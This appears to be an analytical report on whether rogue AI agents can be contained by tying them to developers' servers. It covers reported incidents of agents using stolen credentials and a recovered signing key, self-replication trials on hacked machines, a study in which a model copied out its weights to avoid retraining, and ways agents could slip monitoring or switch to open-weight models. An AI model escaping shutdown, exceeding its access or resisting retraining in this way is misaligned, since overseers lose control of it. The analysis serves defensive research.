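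Identity checks are one way to keep such an agent from becoming a customer. METR reports that agents tried to create accounts on Hugging Face. OpenAI told METR that it had seen no successful attempts, but the agents got in with existing users' credentials. A check at registration may therefore lead an agent to use stolen accounts or get help from a human who can pass the check. A developer can also reserve risky abilities for approved customers. OpenAI does this in part through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which security teams can apply to join. The company presents the program as help for defenders, not as a way to contain agents.

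Usage monitoring can catch an agent after it has obtained an account, but it has to find a rare case among many ordinary ones. Suppose a service has a million accounts and one of them belongs to a runaway agent. A monitor that wrongly flags just 0.1% of legitimate accounts would flag about 1,000 of them. Suspending them all would harm many customers, while investigating each one would give the agent more time. The developer can reduce false alarms by combining several signals, but a cautious agent could try to look like an ordinary programmer.

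When Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests for containing real attack commands. Hugging Face observed that these safeguards couldn't distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker. It instead used an openly released model on its own machines. Stricter monitoring of commercial services could therefore hinder defenders without affecting agents that run on other models.

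Key rotation, the regular replacement of credentials, limits how long a stolen one works. If a developer replaces every credential once a day, a thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average. In July, agents needed only slightly more than 12 hours to spread from one Hugging Face worker to several clusters. Rotation has no effect on an agent that pays for its own account, because the agent receives each new credential as the legitimate customer. It also fails if an agent can issue its own credentials, as agents inside OpenAI could after recovering the signing key on July 19.

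### Agents with staff privileges

An agent may also get around service dependence without leaving approved infrastructure. Some agents have broad access so that they can write code, run experiments or maintain servers. If one of these agents starts unauthorized copies of itself on the company's machines, the host will supply everything the copies need, because the chips are genuine, the key server releases the keys and the requests for inference look like internal work.

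According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorized deployment but could not have made it withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. The finding, published in May, comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The July incident is consistent with METR's finding. Agents gained extensive control of an OpenAI research cluster, but the company was able to stop them once it treated the problem as urgent. The finding is less reassuring about a deployment that nobody has noticed, because a high-priority effort can begin only after someone suspects it is needed.

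The same kinds of defenses apply inside a company. If each agent has its own identity, staff can tell which one made a request and cut that agent off without stopping the others. Before July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package service. The company has since removed that credential from new workloads. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task, and it is working on a way to end them automatically if staff don't respond to an alert.

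These tools have to stay out of reach of the agents they are meant to stop. OpenAI advises defenders to assume that models may attack the systems that control them. A developer can also compare the computing power in use with the work it has approved, which would expose a large unauthorized deployment. A small one would be harder to notice, especially among thousands of legitimate experiments.

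## Copied weights and replacement models running elsewhere

Cutting off inference stops an agent only if it can't get inference anywhere else. Someone who has copied the weights can run them on other machines, and an agent loop can switch to a model that anyone can download. Leaks since 2023 have shown how quickly strangers can put copied weights to use. In 2026, researchers watched AI agents break into machines and install working models on them.

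### Leaked weights

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with roughly 7 to 65 billion weights. It published the code for running the models but gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. On March 3, a link to a copy of the weights appeared on the message board 4chan, and the copy spread through BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another. Hugging Face removed copies from its site at Meta's request, and the code-hosting site GitHub later removed a download script, but neither company could remove copies from people's own machines. Meta had sent the same readable file to many outsiders, which is the situation the darknet argument describes.

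The remaining obstacle was hardware. Willison (2023) noted in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that models of this class usually needed several data center GPUs costing over $8,000 each. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that stores each weight in four bits. This shrank the 7-billion-weight model to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-weight one to just under 8. Willison had the smaller model running on a laptop that night and the larger one the next morning. According to Meta, the larger one outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks.

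By March 13, ten days after the leak, other people had run the smallest model on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer. The phone took 26 seconds per token. At that speed, an agent that writes 500 tokens before each action would have needed over three and a half hours per action, so the phone was not a usable host, though the laptop was.

LLaMA had no lock. The soft locks that Clifford and colleagues later tested target compression, the step that let LLaMA run on laptops. Such a lock might have kept LLaMA off cheap machines until someone repaired the model, but it would still have run on any server with enough memory.

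A commercial developer had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and testers found that it came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older Mistral model. The watermark could help show where the file came from, but it didn't stop anyone from running it. Mensch didn't demand the file's removal and only suggested that the poster "might consider attribution". Attested key release is meant for cases like this one, in which a customer needs to run a model but not to read its weights.

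The press also called two events in 2026 leaks, but neither involved weights. In April, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems. The outsiders could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it identified the accounts. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that a packaging error in March exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That code runs the agent loop, which can't work without a model to call.

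### Agents that install models on other machines

People carried out these leaks. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do the copying itself. They ran more than a thousand trials at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In most trials, two isolated environments on one GPU server served as the agent's machine and its target. The target ran a web application with one deliberate flaw. The agent received a single prompt to break in and set up a working copy of a model and its agent loop there, with no further help. A trial counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

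The table leaves out trials in which the model refused the task. The letter B in the names stands for billions of weights.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
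| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% |

Qwen is Alibaba's family of openly released models, so the Qwen agents had access to their own weights. Service dependence kept the Claude and GPT agents from copying themselves, because their weights were on their developers' servers, but they installed a replacement model instead.

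Some models' success rates fall substantially when refused trials are counted. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of its 124 trials, so its rate falls to 7%. GPT-5.4's falls to 15%. Air and colleagues found that describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could get around the Qwen models' refusals, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

Breaking in was often easier than getting a model running. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 trials but got a model running in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. The skill needed to set up a large model was once a small extra barrier, but that barrier seems to be disappearing.

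Some copies went on to make further copies. In trials that each started from a saved earlier success, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 9% of the time at the second machine and 6% at the third. Multiplying these rates by its success rate at the first machine gives about a one in a thousand chance of getting through all three in a row, if each copy has one attempt and doesn't refuse. A real agent could try repeatedly and from several machines. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no prompts after the first.

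### What the test network left out

Air and colleagues acknowledge that they made the targets easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw, no intrusion detection and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. The agents also received the target's address, and every target had a suitable GPU and enough free disk space. Few internet-facing servers outside the laboratory have such GPUs. Finding one that is also vulnerable would probably be the main bottleneck, and the experiments didn't test that step.

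Palisade also published a simulator that applies the measured rates to an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulation. According to The Decoder, the researchers present this as an upper limit. It is of little use as a forecast because nobody has measured how many such targets exist. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less worried about an out-of-control AI than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks.

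The largest Qwen model in the tests takes up about 119 gigabytes. Defenders can see a transfer of that size and the heavy GPU use that follows, but this activity also looks like normal work in any company that runs AI models. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder.

The trials tested only whether agents can copy a model when told to. Evidence on whether they would choose to is mixed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus, which researchers had trained on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to the end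 of 2025.

None of the copied models needed anything from its old host once an agent had transferred it, because Qwen's weights are an ordinary file. With working attested key release, the agent could still have broken in and moved the file, but it could not have gotten an answer from the model. Even that would have stopped only the agents that copied the weights from their own machines. In some trials, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face instead. Nobody had suggested this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often.

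### Computing power as a dependency nobody designed

A copied or downloaded model still needs chips with enough memory. This requirement results from the model's size, and no developer controls it. The Qwen models that copied themselves most successfully were small. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the single A100 GPU that Qwen3.6-27B needs costs $1–2 an hour, and that renting the two H100s for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B costs $5–8. An agent would have to earn about $9,000–18,000 a year to keep one copy of the smaller model running continuously. A compressed version of that model would fit on the best consumer graphics cards.

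The largest open-weight models need much more hardware. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least seven, and in practice someone would rent a standard server with eight. At the same price per chip, that costs $20–32 an hour, or $175,000–280,000 a year. A criminal group with the $1 million budget that RAND assumes could afford it. If a leading company's model took up five terabytes, it would need at least 63 H100s, or eight such servers with fast connections between them. An order that size is more conspicuous, but many businesses place them.

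METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. It argued that no decisive barrier would stop such agents from obtaining hardware, although people within METR disagreed. The argument is plausible for a small number of copies, because renting a single server is an ordinary purchase that an agent with money could make itself or pay someone to make. The argument is weaker for a large population of agents. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, payment companies can freeze accounts, and thousands of servers are harder to hide than one. But strict checks would burden many legitimate customers, and they wouldn't reach machines that the agent had stolen or bought.

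Later evidence makes theft look more practical. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype worm (a program that spreads from one machine to the next) built by a team that included researchers from the universities of Toronto and Cambridge. The worm plans its next attacks using open-weight models that it runs on the GPUs of machines it has already compromised. Such a program doesn't need a developer's servers or a bank account, but it does need victims with GPUs, the same bottleneck that limits Palisade's agents.

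Keeping hardware is a separate problem from getting it, because a rented server shuts off when the payments stop and a stolen one is lost when its owner notices. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that the AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests persistence as well as obtaining resources, copying out weights and setting up copies on new machines. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues used it to test five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components. Air and colleagues cite later figures from the same institute that show measured capability rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. RepliBench tests the components separately, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could keep itself running for months while people tried to remove it.

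Computing power therefore limits how many copies can run and how good their model can be. This limit applies whether or not a machine is approved, and it weakens whenever a smaller model can do what previously required a larger one.

### Moving to a replacement model

An agent might not need its original weights. It can take its instructions, notes, credentials and tools to another model, where locks on the original weights won't affect it. This is the most serious objection to host dependency because it applies even if every lock works perfectly.

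The move requires little engineering. The Codex loop can already call any server with a compatible interface, and the loops in Palisade's Qwen trials were free, openly published programs. Open-weight models can also do demanding security work. Hugging Face ran one, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to analyze the July attack, which kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company. An agent would also have a privacy reason to prefer such a model, since no provider would be reading its requests.

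An agent that switches to an open-weight model loses ability. As of December 2026, the best of these models are Chinese and trail the leading public models by some months. In October, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers saw China's embrace of such models as narrowing the gap with the United States. The gap also varies by task. In Palisade's trials, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, then about two months old, but did far worse than Claude Opus 4.6. An agent leaving a laboratory might lose more than these comparisons show, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

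A rough calculation shows what a delay of some months could mean. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. If open-weight models are g months behind and improve at the same pace, the tasks they can complete are shorter by a factor of

2^(g/4)

A six-month gap shortens the tasks an agent can finish by a factor of about 2.8, and a one-year gap by a factor of 8. An agent that could finish a 24-hour task would manage tasks of only eight or nine hours after a six-month downgrade. This would be a real handicap in attacking a well-defended target but would barely matter for sending fraudulent email. It would also be temporary, because the agent could switch again whenever someone released a better model.

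Defenders of host dependency can reply that an agent that has switched to a weaker open model adds little to the existing danger. Anyone can download the same model, give it a malicious prompt and let it run. If the world can cope with those agents, it can probably cope with one more. On this view, host dependency succeeds if it keeps the most capable models from running outside approved infrastructure, even if weaker models can still run there.

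The reply is right about ability, but it overlooks what the stronger model may have left in the notes. Before the switch, it could have found flaws in other companies' software, collected working credentials or written a detailed plan. A weaker model can use these even if it couldn't have produced them. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July, when a second model used signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind. Developers can limit what a weaker model inherits by keeping logs and credentials on their own servers, where an agent loop that moves elsewhere can't take them. That also makes the agent less convenient for customers, who often want it to work with files on their own computers.

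### Distillation and the size of the gap

A lock offers more protection against replacement when the replacement models are further behind, but distillation may be narrowing that gap. Locks on the weights don't prevent distillation, because it needs only a large number of the original model's answers. Service dependence doesn't prevent it either, because the developer sells those answers.

On September 8, 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models in this way. According to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026), the agencies described industrial-scale operations and raised the possibility that the Chinese government knew of them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the six. Months earlier, according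 to the OECD record, Anthropic had accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Spreading the questions over many accounts makes each account look more like an ordinary customer's.

In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Developers do commonly distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and the practice isn't illegal in itself. The objection is to distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict.

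The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side offered a measurement, and each has an interest in its own answer. The US government is arguing for tighter controls, while people close to the developers would rather credit their engineers. A fair test would compare otherwise similar models trained with and without a rival's outputs, but no company has an incentive to publish one.

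The answer affects how long a lock on a model's original weights would keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. If distillation is the main cause, developers could widen the gap by detecting and blocking it, and the lock would be useful for longer. If Chinese developers would have caught up anyway through their own research, blocking distillation would gain little time, and the lock would protect the model's special abilities only until the next few open releases.

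A rogue agent could in principle distill its own model before leaving. Air and colleagues mention distillation as one way for a capable system to run on less hardware. The agent would need a great many of its own answers and the computing power to train on them, and the result would be an imitation. Adding a few special skills to an open-weight model would take less data and computing power than distillation, and would probably leave fewer traces than moving terabytes of weights.

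### Whether it is still the same agent

An agent that changes models keeps its instructions and its record of what it has done, but a new model interprets them. Whether this makes it a different agent depends on where its goals were. If they were in the prompt, as when someone tells an agent to solve a test by any means, the new model receives the same goal in the same words. If they came from training, they are in the old model's weights, and the agent loses them unless it can describe them well enough for the new model to adopt.

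80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains why an agent might seize extra computing power simply to finish its task: training rewards models for pursuing an assigned problem with whatever means they can find. Such an agent could easily write down its goal and hand it to a replacement model. A model with hidden aims of its own would have less reason to use a replacement, because its successor might not share those aims. It would care more about copying its own weights, so locking them to approved infrastructure would hinder it more.

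A replacement may also refuse the work. In Palisade's chain trials, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused none of the 114 attempts at the second machine but 327 of the 421 at the third, although every copy had the same weights. Even an exact copy may not continue the project, and a different model with different safety training is even less predictable. The agent can best guard against this by choosing a model whose refusals someone has already removed.

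The question of identity makes little difference to the agent's victims. A stolen password works no matter which model uses it, and Hugging Face would have had to rebuild the same machines either way. A change of model matters more to whoever is trying to stop the agent. As long as the agent runs on its original model, one company can shut it down, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order that company to do so. If the agent switched to downloaded weights, it would keep running even if the developer fully obeyed the order. Someone would then have to find the machines it runs on and persuade their owners, or the companies that rent them out, to turn them off.
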